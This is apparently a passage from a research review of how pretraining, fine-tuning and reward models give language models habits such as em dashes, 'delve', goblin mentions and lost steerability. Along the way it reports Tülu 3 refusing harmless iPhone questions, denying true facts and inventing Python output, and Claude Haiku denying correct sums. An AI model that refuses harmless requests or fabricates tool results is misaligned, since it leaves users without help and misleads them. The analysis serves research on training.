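For comparison, Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays by people. They averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate is well above that average but below the highest rate among the essays, so it wouldn't prove that a machine wrote a text. The habit is noticeable partly because one assistant writes this way for a great many people.

### Markdown, old books and raters' taste

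Freeburg traces the habit to markdown. The em dash has no special meaning in markdown, but hyphens do, and they usually mark a boundary, such as the start of a list item or a line between sections. On this account, a model that has seen a lot of markdown learns to mark boundaries with dashes. When an instruction forbids formatting, the model still uses em dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation.

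The experiment supports this account less than Freeburg suggests. GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes when markdown was banned, as we would expect if the two were unrelated. Claude Opus 4.6 provides better evidence of a link, because a markdown ban that didn't mention em dashes removed 98% of them. But asking for unformatted text might also have changed Claude's style more generally.

Goedecke suggests in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that models' heavy use of em dashes comes from older books. GPT-3.5 didn't have this habit, while GPT-4o used roughly ten times as many em dashes. Between the two releases, AI companies began looking for more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic started scanning print books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. If the scanned books were older than the pirated ebooks companies had used before, they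 probably contained more em dashes.

Goedecke's figures suggest that this effect would be too small. In the study of English punctuation that the post cites, dashes peaked in 1860 at about 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. Even a model trained only on books from 1860 would write about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words if it matched their punctuation, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Goedecke also wonders why the models' prose doesn't otherwise resemble *Moby-Dick*, and acknowledges that the scanned books may not have been older.

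A third explanation is that human raters prefer answers with em dashes, perhaps because they sound polished or conversational. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports a similar explanation from Altman, who told a podcast host that OpenAI had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. This is the most direct evidence about the habit's origin, although it concerns only one company and doesn't identify a training stage. The raters' dialect is a less likely cause. OpenAI hired many raters in Africa, but in a collection of Nigerian English that Goedecke checked, em dashes were less than a tenth as common as in English generally.

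All three causes could contribute, and newer models may also pick up the habit from earlier assistants' text in their pretraining data.

### Four em dashes from a base model

Freeburg argues that models pick up the em dash habit in pretraining and that post-training determines how strong it is. The only base model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and its tuned version wrote none in 9,241.

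Four em dashes are very little evidence of a habit. The base model's rate, 0.49 per 1,000 words, is less than a sixth of the human average, and any model trained on English would write an em dash occasionally. The drop to zero after tuning could also be chance, because if both versions used em dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. The larger test is some evidence that the reduction is real, since the tuned Llama models wrote none there either.

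The result therefore shows that post-training removed a weak tendency, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4.1 or Claude acquired a strong one. The theory is also hard to refute, as Freeburg acknowledges, because it attributes frequent use of em dashes to amplification and infrequent use to suppression.

A better test would use a model family whose assistant writes many em dashes. Freeburg says that the necessary base models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek aren't public, but DeepSeek released the base version of V3. Counting em dashes in its continuations of ordinary essays would show how much of the assistant's habit existed before post-training. If Olmo 3's final models also write many em dashes, researchers could use its checkpoints to repeat the count after each training stage.

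Differences between companies are weaker evidence of post-training's effect, because their pretraining data differ too. OpenAI's em dash rate fell from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4, so a company can greatly reduce the default rate, but these figures don't show how OpenAI did it.

### "Delve" and the preferences of raters

Juzek and Ward (2024) studied favourite words on a larger scale in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", whose use in biomedical abstracts rose sharply between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious explanation, and which GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The words were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's output, so the model wasn't simply reproducing their frequency in ordinary text. They also weren't especially common in any national variety of English,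 which counts against the popular idea, accepted by Goedecke, that "delve" comes from African English. However, the samples of most varieties were small.

A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with its tuned version. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020, and each produced more than two million words. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The second increase is very uncertain because the base version used "nuanced" only once or twice. Still, of 32 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots, 28 were more common in the tuned version.

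To test whether raters could have caused this, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose between two abstracts on the same subject, one with many words the tuned model overuses and one with few. The researchers excluded abstracts with the best-known of these words, such as "delve", because participants might recognize them. After they removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of the overused words.

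Even such a slight preference could matter under the formula for preference training given earlier. If the two abstracts started out equally likely, the preferred one would end up with about 72% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02.

But it isn't clear that the preference is real. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, and its estimate was 0.524. They report that this differs significantly from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, which is not significant by the usual threshold.

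"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the explanation badly. When the abstract with more favourite words included it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have recognized the word as typical of chatbots, which raters in earlier years wouldn't have done.

Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between the two Llama models mainly to preference training, but the tuned version had also been through SFT. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows that SFT can establish a favourite word. When asked to pick any word, 105 models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 tries, but the word made up 14% of answers after SFT, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

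Parikh's other prompts fit the sharpening hypothesis better. They ask for a member of a category. When asked for a tree, for example, nearly all models answer "oak". Parikh compared the probabilities of the most popular answers and found that the base models already gave the overall favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories. SFT made OLMo 3.1 32B more likely to give these answers without changing how often the favourite ranked first.

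Preference training may have more influence on sentence patterns. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Both SFT and preference optimization tended to make it more common in open models. Three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" higher than the same content rearranged as "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. One of the other two favoured the rearranged version.

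A complete ban on this construction would remove good sentences along with bad ones. Peng and colleagues classified 52.8% of the models' 307 uses as correct but unnecessary and only 1.3% as defective. The rest served a purpose, such as correcting a misunderstanding.

### Naming the forbidden feature

To forbid em dashes, a user normally has to mention them, which could make them more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with an obvious one-word answer, which the prompt told the model not to give. Naming the forbidden word made it more likely in just over a quarter of the cases where the model gave it anyway, but also in 13% of the cases where the model avoided it, so a rise in probability doesn't always lead to failure.

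The ban failed much more often for words the model was already likely to produce. It failed in 5% of samples when the model would otherwise have produced the word less than 20% of the time, and in 44% when the model would have produced it at least 80% of the time. In the rare failures with unlikely words, the instruction typically made the word more probable. The study didn't test bans that don't name the word, so it can't show whether an indirect instruction would work better.

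These rates come from one-word answers and may not apply to punctuation, but they show why it is difficult to keep em dashes out of a long text. If a model broke the ban at 5% of the places where an em dash could go, and these failures were independent, a text with 50 such places would have only about an 8% chance of containing no em dashes.

In Freeburg's test, explicitly forbidding em dashes cut GPT-4.1's rate from 8.20 to 3.86 and DeepSeek V3's from 4.75 to 1.57. Any priming effect from naming the em dash must have been smaller than the benefit of saying exactly what to avoid.

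An instruction that names a sentence pattern can also work. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, had three sizes of Claude write Italian speeches, essays and promotional texts, with and without a one-line instruction that asked for affirmative sentences and gave examples of "not X, but Y" phrasing to avoid. With the instruction, the pattern became 72% less common in speeches, 70% in essays and 48% in promotional texts, though the last reduction could be chance. The two larger models stopped using the pattern, and the smallest used it about half as much. These figures are rough because the experiment had only 72 texts, and it doesn't separate the effect of asking for affirmative sentences from the effect of giving examples.

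If the text is corrected afterwards, the model doesn't have to suppress the pattern while writing. In a small follow-up test, Boggia had a model rewrite its drafts affirmatively, and the pattern disappeared. Em dashes are even easier to fix because ordinary software can find every one, although someone still has to choose the replacement punctuation.

### The same habit in different assistants

Without restrictions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes at fairly similar rates, 11.51 and 8.46 per 1,000 words in the short essays and 14.03 and 12.91 in the long ones. When em dashes were forbidden, GPT-4.1 still used many and Claude used none. The habit's overall frequency therefore doesn't by itself predict how hard it is to override, which is a problem for the simplest version of the strength hypothesis. If post-training produced the habit in both models, as Freeburg believes, a post-training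 origin doesn't by itself predict this either.

Freeburg suggests that resistance depends on how deeply post-training embedded the habit, but the study's only evidence of that depth is the resistance itself, so this doesn't explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than GPT-4.1 and may just be better at following instructions in general. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Haiku 3.5 came out before GPT-4.1, and the markdown instruction alone cut its em dashes from 7.51 per 1,000 words to 0.18.

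Banning semicolons or commas in the same essays would help separate the two explanations. If GPT-4.1 also failed to avoid marks it doesn't overuse, the main problem would be that it generally struggles to follow a prohibition throughout a text. If it failed only with em dashes, the cause would more likely be the way it acquired that habit.

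## Odd habits traced to their training data in GPT-5 and Tülu 3

Explanations of the em dash habit remain guesses, partly because outsiders can't search the training data of the models that overuse em dashes. OpenAI can search its own data, and in April 2026 it explained another habit, its models' growing tendency to mention goblins. Tülu 3's post-training data are public, so outside researchers could retrain models without the examples they suspected of causing a habit.

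### A reward for playful answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) starts in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. ChatGPT used "goblin" 2.75 times as often after the launch as before it, and "gremlin" 1.52 times as often, typically in metaphors.

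The words became still more common with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. This time OpenAI found them concentrated in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses, or (66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5).

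The published part of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions describes a playful, enthusiastic mentor and doesn't mention goblins. But OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the personality, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that fitted it. OpenAI later compared the rewards for answers to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, answers that contained one of the words tended to get a higher reward.

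If the words made no difference to the reward, answers containing them would score higher in roughly half the datasets. The 76.2% figure therefore shows a clear bias, but not how large the bonus was. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have been for that playfulness rather than the word. The effect on the model would be similar either way, because reinforcement learning rewards whole answers. OpenAI could test which one raised the score by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same answer and scoring both versions.

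### Goblins without the Nerdy instructions

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, yet goblins also became more common in other answers. When OpenAI tracked both rates during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion. To take made-up numbers, if goblins appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others, and training tripled the first rate to 3%, it would also triple the second to 0.03%. For a rare word, this pattern amounts to

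ln p(goblin | prompt) = a(prompt) + b

where a depends on the prompt and b is the same for all prompts. Training apparently raised b.

The formula for the ideal result of RLHF applies to each prompt separately, so it predicts that responses to a prompt with no extra reward for goblins will mention them as often as before. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes a word likelier in one context can make it likelier in others. The KL penalty does little to prevent this when the word is rare, because tripling a rate of 0.01% adds only about 0.00013 to the KL divergence.

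If both rates grew by the same factor, the ratio between them stayed about the same during the training that OpenAI tracked. Goblins may therefore be concentrated in Nerdy answers mostly because the instructions invite playful writing, and not because the reward applied only to those answers.

Some researchers deliberately try to confine a habit to one prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes training a model on an unwanted trait under a prompt that requests it, so that the model won't show the trait without that prompt. The Nerdy instructions may have failed to confine the goblin habit because they requested playfulness in general, not creatures. OpenAI reports no experiment testing this explanation. It also reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether something else was also making goblins more common.

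### From rewarded answers to fine-tuning examples

The habit then entered the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as SFT examples, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were relevant to the conversation. Checking relevance is necessary because frequency alone doesn't make a word a tic. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need".

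OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This drop could have happened without any change in the model, because users could no longer select the instructions that produced most of the mentions. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model mentions goblins, trains on its own answers and then mentions them more. Copying alone wouldn't cause this increase, because a model trained on typical answers from its predecessor should use a word about as often as the predecessor did, as Skobelev and colleagues' work on SFT implies. The examples must have contained more goblins than typical answers. This could happen if, for example, developers chose the answers with the highest rewards or included Nerdy answers without the Nerdy instructions.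 With the made-up rates above, if a tenth of the examples were Nerdy answers and 1% of those mentioned goblins, the overall rate would be 0.109%, about eleven times the ordinary rate. OpenAI doesn't explain how it selected the examples or whether it kept the instructions in them.

### The ban in Codex

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's messages. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It makes an exception for creatures clearly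 relevant to the user's request. According to an Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban appears twice in instructions of more than 3,500 words.

OpenAI gives no measure of how well the ban worked. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions one user who still saw goblins after the update. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small test in which several GPT models were asked for one-word answers, with and without the Codex system prompt. The table shows how many of ten answers were "goblin".

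| Request | Model | No system prompt | Codex system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite word that starts with g and ends with n | GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Creature that starts with G | GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 8 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 0 to 3 could easily be. The second request was also a poor test of the ban, because it asked for a creature and told the model to ignore its system prompt. OpenAI wrote the ban for GPT-5.5, which didn't answer "goblin" in either condition, so these results can't show whether the ban helped that model.

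The post cited the scarcity of goblins in one-word answers as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But this test could easily miss the habit, because OpenAI had seen it in metaphors, and a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor.

The comparison also varies the whole system prompt, not just the ban, and the prompt's other contents may matter a good deal. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" ten times out of ten without the Codex prompt and "Good" ten times out of ten with it. A better test is possible because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with only the goblin lines deleted. Someone could run the same programming tasks with and without those lines and count the mentions of creatures.

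### Gremlins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and some evidence suggests it did. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that "gremlin" first appeared in the blogger's chats in November 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o. "Goblin" followed in March 2025, probably from the same model, and "gremlin" was frequent that spring. The words appeared in casual conversation and never in Codex, where the blogger wrote more formally.

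Ace Linguist suspects that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. OpenAI made a deal in 2024 to train on Reddit's content and reportedly made another with Tumblr's parent company. The words may also have come from programmers' writing. A commenter in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a March 2026 Hacker News discussion, points out that engineers often blame "gremlins in the machine" for unexplained faults.

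OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend wasn't the cause, because it would have spread goblins more evenly across ChatGPT. This is a good argument against internet text as the whole explanation, but pretraining may still have taught the models to use goblins in playful writing, which the Nerdy reward then made much more common. One person's chats with GPT-4o can't show where the words began, because GPT-4o had been through post-training too. OpenAI could count goblins in playful text from the base models behind GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but its account doesn't include such a count.

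### Franklin and the lightning rod

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) were better placed to find a cause in *Chunky Post-Training*. They studied Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers assembled about 940,000 SFT examples from many datasets, or "chunks", each meant to teach a particular behaviour. A model can also learn something unintended from a chunk if a feature of the chunk's prompts happens to accompany a certain kind of answer.

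One part of Tülu 3's training data, CoCoNot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, for example when a question rests on a false premise. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the target answer explains that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also denied true claims when asked questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not invent it.

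These 250 examples make up less than 0.03% of the SFT data. They could still strongly affect answers to this type of question, because a model could get all 250 right by rejecting the premise of every question phrased as "When did X invent Y?", without using what it knew about X and Y.

Other habits also began with similarly small groups of training examples. Tülu 3 learned from 220 examples who had made it, and then sometimes named the Allen Institute as the maker of other companies' models. It also refused to answer harmless questions about the iPhone 13 after training on several examples in which a model refused to give technical details of the phone.

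### Finding the examples and changing them

To find habits like these, Murray and colleagues built an automatic search. A language model writes prompts that combine features such as "mentions physics" or "asks for yes or no", and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for a chosen fault, such as denying a true statement. The next round is more likely to use features from high-scoring cases. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, each with about 360 prompts per round.

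A second tool, TURF, traces a faulty answer back to the training data. Beforehand, a language model lists ten features of each training prompt and ten of each training answer, and software groups the prompt features into 25,000 clusters. TURF then traces the answer in three steps.

1. Judge models pick out the features of the faulty answer that best account for the fault.
2. For each one, the tool finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data.
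3. It counts which clusters of prompt features occur with those answers. The likely trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

When a prompt used formal vocabulary, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code. TURF's count for formal vocabulary was 831 out of 1,000. A keyword search supported the link, since "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data and 85% of them are in a single coding dataset.

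To test for cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models on altered data. Models denied fewer true claims about inventors when they were trained on fewer examples that rejected false claims, or on more examples that correctly answered questions about true ones. Removing the rest of CoCoNot also reduced these denials, so the 250 inventor questions weren't the only cause. The other examples taught models a general tendency to contradict users, which made the specific habit stronger.

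The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in all cases. Developers could therefore correct this habit by deleting or balancing examples, without losing the behaviour they wanted. Balancing seems safer when the original examples teach something useful, because it shows the model where the behaviour should stop.

### What removal shows that a base model can't

Removing one group of examples and retraining isolates that group's effect. Comparing base Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3 might have shown that the false denials began in post-training, but it couldn't have separated the effect of the inventor questions from that of the other changes between the two models, including the chat format, the other 940,000 or so examples, and the later DPO and RLVR. Retraining also avoids the need for a prompt that works equally well for a base model and an assistant, since all the retrained models are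 assistants.

The clearest example is a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", that Tülu 3 often adds to the end of its solutions to two-part mathematics problems. The phrase occurs in more than 100,000 of its SFT examples, and in 93% of those whose prompts have parts labelled "1." and "2.". Murray and colleagues found that a model trained without the phrase in its SFT data never used it on such problems, while a model trained on a mix of examples with and without it used it at an intermediate rate.

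They conclude that the phrase isn't a leftover from pretraining. Training on solutions without it could in principle have suppressed a weak tendency in the base model, but the habit clearly depended on the SFT data. This is a problem for the strictest form of the sharpening hypothesis. Llama could produce the phrase before post-training, since the words are ordinary English, but nothing suggests that it tended to end calculations with it.

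By this standard, OpenAI's evidence about goblins is good but incomplete. The audit found a reward biased toward goblins, and mentions of them became more frequent during the training that used it. OpenAI then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. Even if goblins disappear from later models, nobody outside the company will know which of these changes was responsible.

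### A frontier model that rejects correct sums

The search found similar faults in commercial models. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply's second sentence shows that the model had the right sum available when it wrote "No".

The fault depended on how the question was worded. In 20 tries per wording, Haiku always denied the sum when asked "Is 2+5=7?" or "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear rule for the differences. The fault looks like Tülu 3's habit of denying true claims about inventors, and a dataset meant to discourage agreement with false statements could explain both. But Anthropic's training data aren't public, and *Chunky Post-Training* doesn't trace Haiku's fault to any examples.

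### Whether later training removes the habits

The retraining experiments stopped after SFT, so they don't show what reinforcement learning would have done to the altered models. For other habits, Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3's released checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They added the suspected trigger to prompts that lacked it and measured how much more often the habit appeared.

They did this for three habits in the 8-billion-parameter version. Tülu 3 gave unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian, wrote code without an introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and used a particular type of mathematical solution when a problem came with an elaborate story. DPO and RLVR weakened some of these habits and strengthened others, without a clear pattern, and usually didn't eliminate them. Larger versions of Tülu 3 also had such habits, but the smallest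 followed the accidental patterns most consistently.

Tülu 3 called a Python program for algebra 50% more often when test questions were rewritten in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, and its accuracy fell. It can't run Python, so it sometimes invented the program's output. In one of its mathematics training datasets, many problems used LaTeX and 65% of the answers called the program. The habit persisted through RLVR on mathematics.

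### What examples and system prompts do

Murray and colleagues also tried to suppress the false denials by placing example exchanges before the question in the prompt. A single exchange in which the assistant accepted a true claim reduced the denials compared with no examples. Surprisingly, so did exchanges on unrelated subjects and exchanges in which the assistant rejected claims. Ten examples of rejection reduced the denials more than one example of correct acceptance did.

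Copying can't explain this, because a model that copied the rejections would have denied more true claims. Murray and colleagues think the extra text makes the prompt less like the training data, in which the question about an inventor appeared by itself. If so, part of a demonstration's benefit may not depend on its content. Experiments that compare one demonstration with none, as those on Memo Trap did, can't detect this. They would need a third condition with an irrelevant exchange of the same length.

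Murray and colleagues reran the search on Claude with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but didn't disappear. They plot the reduction without stating its size. The prompts are long and describe in detail how Claude should behave, so either their length or their content could explain the reduction. They didn't write a system prompt for Tülu 3's habits or test any on Tülu 3.

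### Habits that pass from one model to the next

The goblin case shows how a habit can appear at one stage of training but be caused by another. If researchers could examine GPT-5.5's checkpoints, they might well find that goblins became common during SFT. But the SFT examples probably contained goblins because a reward had favoured them in an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Only the history of the data would reveal this. OpenAI could reconstruct part of that history because it had written or generated much of the data. A developer who fine-tunes on another company's outputs, as the Olmo 3 team did with answers from GPT-4.1 and other models, usually can't trace the data's history in this way.

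Assistants' habits can also enter pretraining data through public text. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A base model trained on those abstracts would learn some of the words that earlier assistants used unusually often, from text published under human authors' names. Comparing the base model with its tuned version would then suggest that the habit came from pretraining.

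Filtering can interrupt the process when a developer knows which word to look for. OpenAI could remove creature words from its own examples because someone had noticed the goblins, but a habit of sentence structure is harder to find and nearly impossible to delete from a web crawl. Training text from 2026 will also include many news articles about ChatGPT and goblins, and a base model could learn from them that an AI assistant is supposed to mention goblins.

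## Models trained toward one viewpoint and asked for the other

Murray and colleagues removed examples from Tülu 3's training data to see whether a habit disappeared. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) instead gave existing models a new preference, strengthened it step by step, and checked along the way whether an instruction could still override it.

The preferences here concern values, such as individualism, rather than words or punctuation. A strong default isn't necessarily a fault. An assistant can reasonably suggest recipes with meat to people who haven't mentioned their diet, provided it stops when someone says they are vegan. The vegan depends on the assistant's in-context steerability, which is how reliably it adopts a behaviour or viewpoint when the prompt asks for it. A model can have a very strong default and still be fully steerable, so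 the two need separate measurements.

### Three tests on one question

The questions come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection based on Geert Hofstede's theory of cultural differences. GPT-4 wrote the 2,953 questions and researchers checked them by hand. Each question offers two answers from opposite ends of one of six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, or comfort versus discomfort with uncertainty. One question is which method of evaluation is more effective in schools. Reasonable people could choose either the individualist answer, which is to assess each student on personal performance, or the collectivist answer, which is to assess the whole class on what it achieves as a group.

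Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model to give the individualist answer to such questions and another to give the collectivist answer. They did the same for the other five dimensions, making 12 training runs for each model and method. Each run used between 219 and 254 questions. They held out every question about work or family to test whether a preference would spread to new topics.

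Each model was tested with three prompts. The default prompt contains the question and the two options, with no mention of a viewpoint. The steering prompt adds a description of one side and a statement that an answer inconsistent with it is wrong. The recognition prompt includes the same description, but with instructions to choose the option that fits it better and a note that the question is not about the model's own preference.

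The model answers A or B. To cancel any preference for a letter, the researchers show the options in both orders and average the probabilities. The score for side v is

s(v) = ½ [P₁(letter for v) + P₂(letter for v)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two orders. The default measure is the share of questions on which the trained side has the higher score. Steerability is stricter. A question counts only if the model picks the individualist option when told to be individualist and the collectivist option when told to be collectivist. A model that ignores the instruction therefore gets 0%, and one that guesses gets about 25%. Recognition works the same way, with both descriptions matched to the right option.

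### From 88% to under 1%

Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of the test questions. After three passes of SFT over the training questions, it did so on 0.9%, and by default it always took the trained side. That rate had already dropped to 27% after 48 updates, about 3% of the way through training.

The preference generalized to questions about work and family, which no model had seen in training. On these, the default answer took the trained side 99% of the time, and steerability was about 1%. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also became harder to steer as SFT continued.

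Llama-3.1 clearly favoured one side from the start on five of the six dimensions. On these five, steerability fell faster when training pushed towards the other side. This is a little surprising, since one might expect an existing preference to become fixed sooner. A possible reason is that SFT makes larger updates when the model assigns the target answer a low probability, so reversing a preference changes the model more than reinforcing it does.

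### Changing the KL penalty

Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. The values below are converted so that, as before, a small β means a weak penalty and strong optimization.

The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini show most clearly that a model can have a strong default without losing steerability. At every β from 2 down to 0.05, the model almost always chose the trained side by default. But steerability was above 80% at β = 2 and below 25% at β = 0.05, a difference that testing only the default would have missed.

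The DPO loss suggests why. For one pair of answers it is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−βm)))

where m is how much the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen since training began. Suppose training continues until the loss is 0.0025, which requires βm to be about 6. At β = 2, m is then 3, and the odds have grown by a factor of 20. At β = 0.05, m would have to be 120. The actual runs may have stopped well short of that, but a small β keeps pushing long after the default has changed sides. The default measure can't register this extra strength, because it records only which answer is more likely.

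The RLHF runs, on Llama-3.1, are messier. The table shows the models at the end of training, with reward models fitted to unanimous preferences.

| β | Default on the trained side | Probability left on the letters A and B | Valid free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.41 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.13 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.41 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.36 | 91% |
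| 0.005 | 96% | 0.29 | 87% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 0.41 | 66% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 0.41 | 67% |

With a strong penalty, many models kept the preference they had before training, as the formula for the ideal result of RLHF predicts. The typical reward gap between the two answers was only 0.08 for one reward model, so at β = 0.2 the odds should grow by a factor of exp(0.4), or about 1.5. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every β, faster when β was smaller.

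The third column shows that most of the probability moved to text other than the two options, which points to a problem with the method. The reward and the KL penalty cover only the two option sentences, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, so nothing in the objective discourages this shift. Ordinary RLHF penalizes changes to the model's whole response, so it might do less damage at the same β. The SFT result is more reliable because in six of the 12 SFT runs, the final model still put at least 80% of its probability on the two letters, and steerability in those runs was also at most 0.9%.

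Disagreement among raters did little to stop the default from moving to the trained side. The researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions and fitted new reward models, which still learned to favour the majority side almost everywhere. At β = 0.001, the default was on the trained side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous preferences. With 45% of the answers reversed, the figure was 70%.

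### Unable to recognize the answer, or not following the instruction

A model might fail to give the collectivist answer because it can't identify the collectivist option, or because it can but picks the other one. The recognition prompt is meant to separate these cases. If the model passes recognition on a question but fails steering, it evidently identified the right option but didn't follow the instruction.

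In most steering failures, the model also failed the recognition test. After SFT, Llama-3.1 passed the recognition test on 11% of questions and failed to follow the steering instructions on 99.1%. The model had therefore matched both descriptions to the right options in only about a tenth of its steering failures. Dierking and colleagues conclude that steerability loss is largely a "can't" failure and only to a small extent a "won't" failure.

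The recognition test may overstate how much ability the model lost. It offers the same kind of choice as the training questions, and training rewarded one side whatever the question was. A model with a strong enough habit of choosing the individualist option would choose it even when asked which option is collectivist, even if it could still tell them apart.

A model can also follow instructions without passing the recognition test. Before training, Llama-3.1 scored 76% on recognition and 88% on steerability, so on at least 12% of the questions it followed both instructions but failed to match the same descriptions to the options. The gap was larger when the experiment was repeated with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree: before training, the model scored 13% on recognition and 46% on steerability. One-sided SFT then lowered steerability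 to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so the two scores don't always fall together.

The free-form answers are further evidence that the models retained more than the recognition test suggests. The researchers removed the two options, asked for an answer in a few sentences, and had a judge model rate its viewpoint from 1 to 7. In the last column below, 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully took the side opposed to training, as instructed.

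| SFT updates | Multiple choice, both instructions followed | Free-form answers told to take the untrained side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| Final model | 0.9% | 5.12 |

At 1,314 updates, the model almost never chose the untrained side's option when told to, but its prose still leaned that way on average, so it very likely still distinguished the two viewpoints. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because an average declines gradually, while the multiple-choice test counts a question as failed if the model disobeys either instruction. The prose average of 4.89 could also include many answers that took the wrong side.

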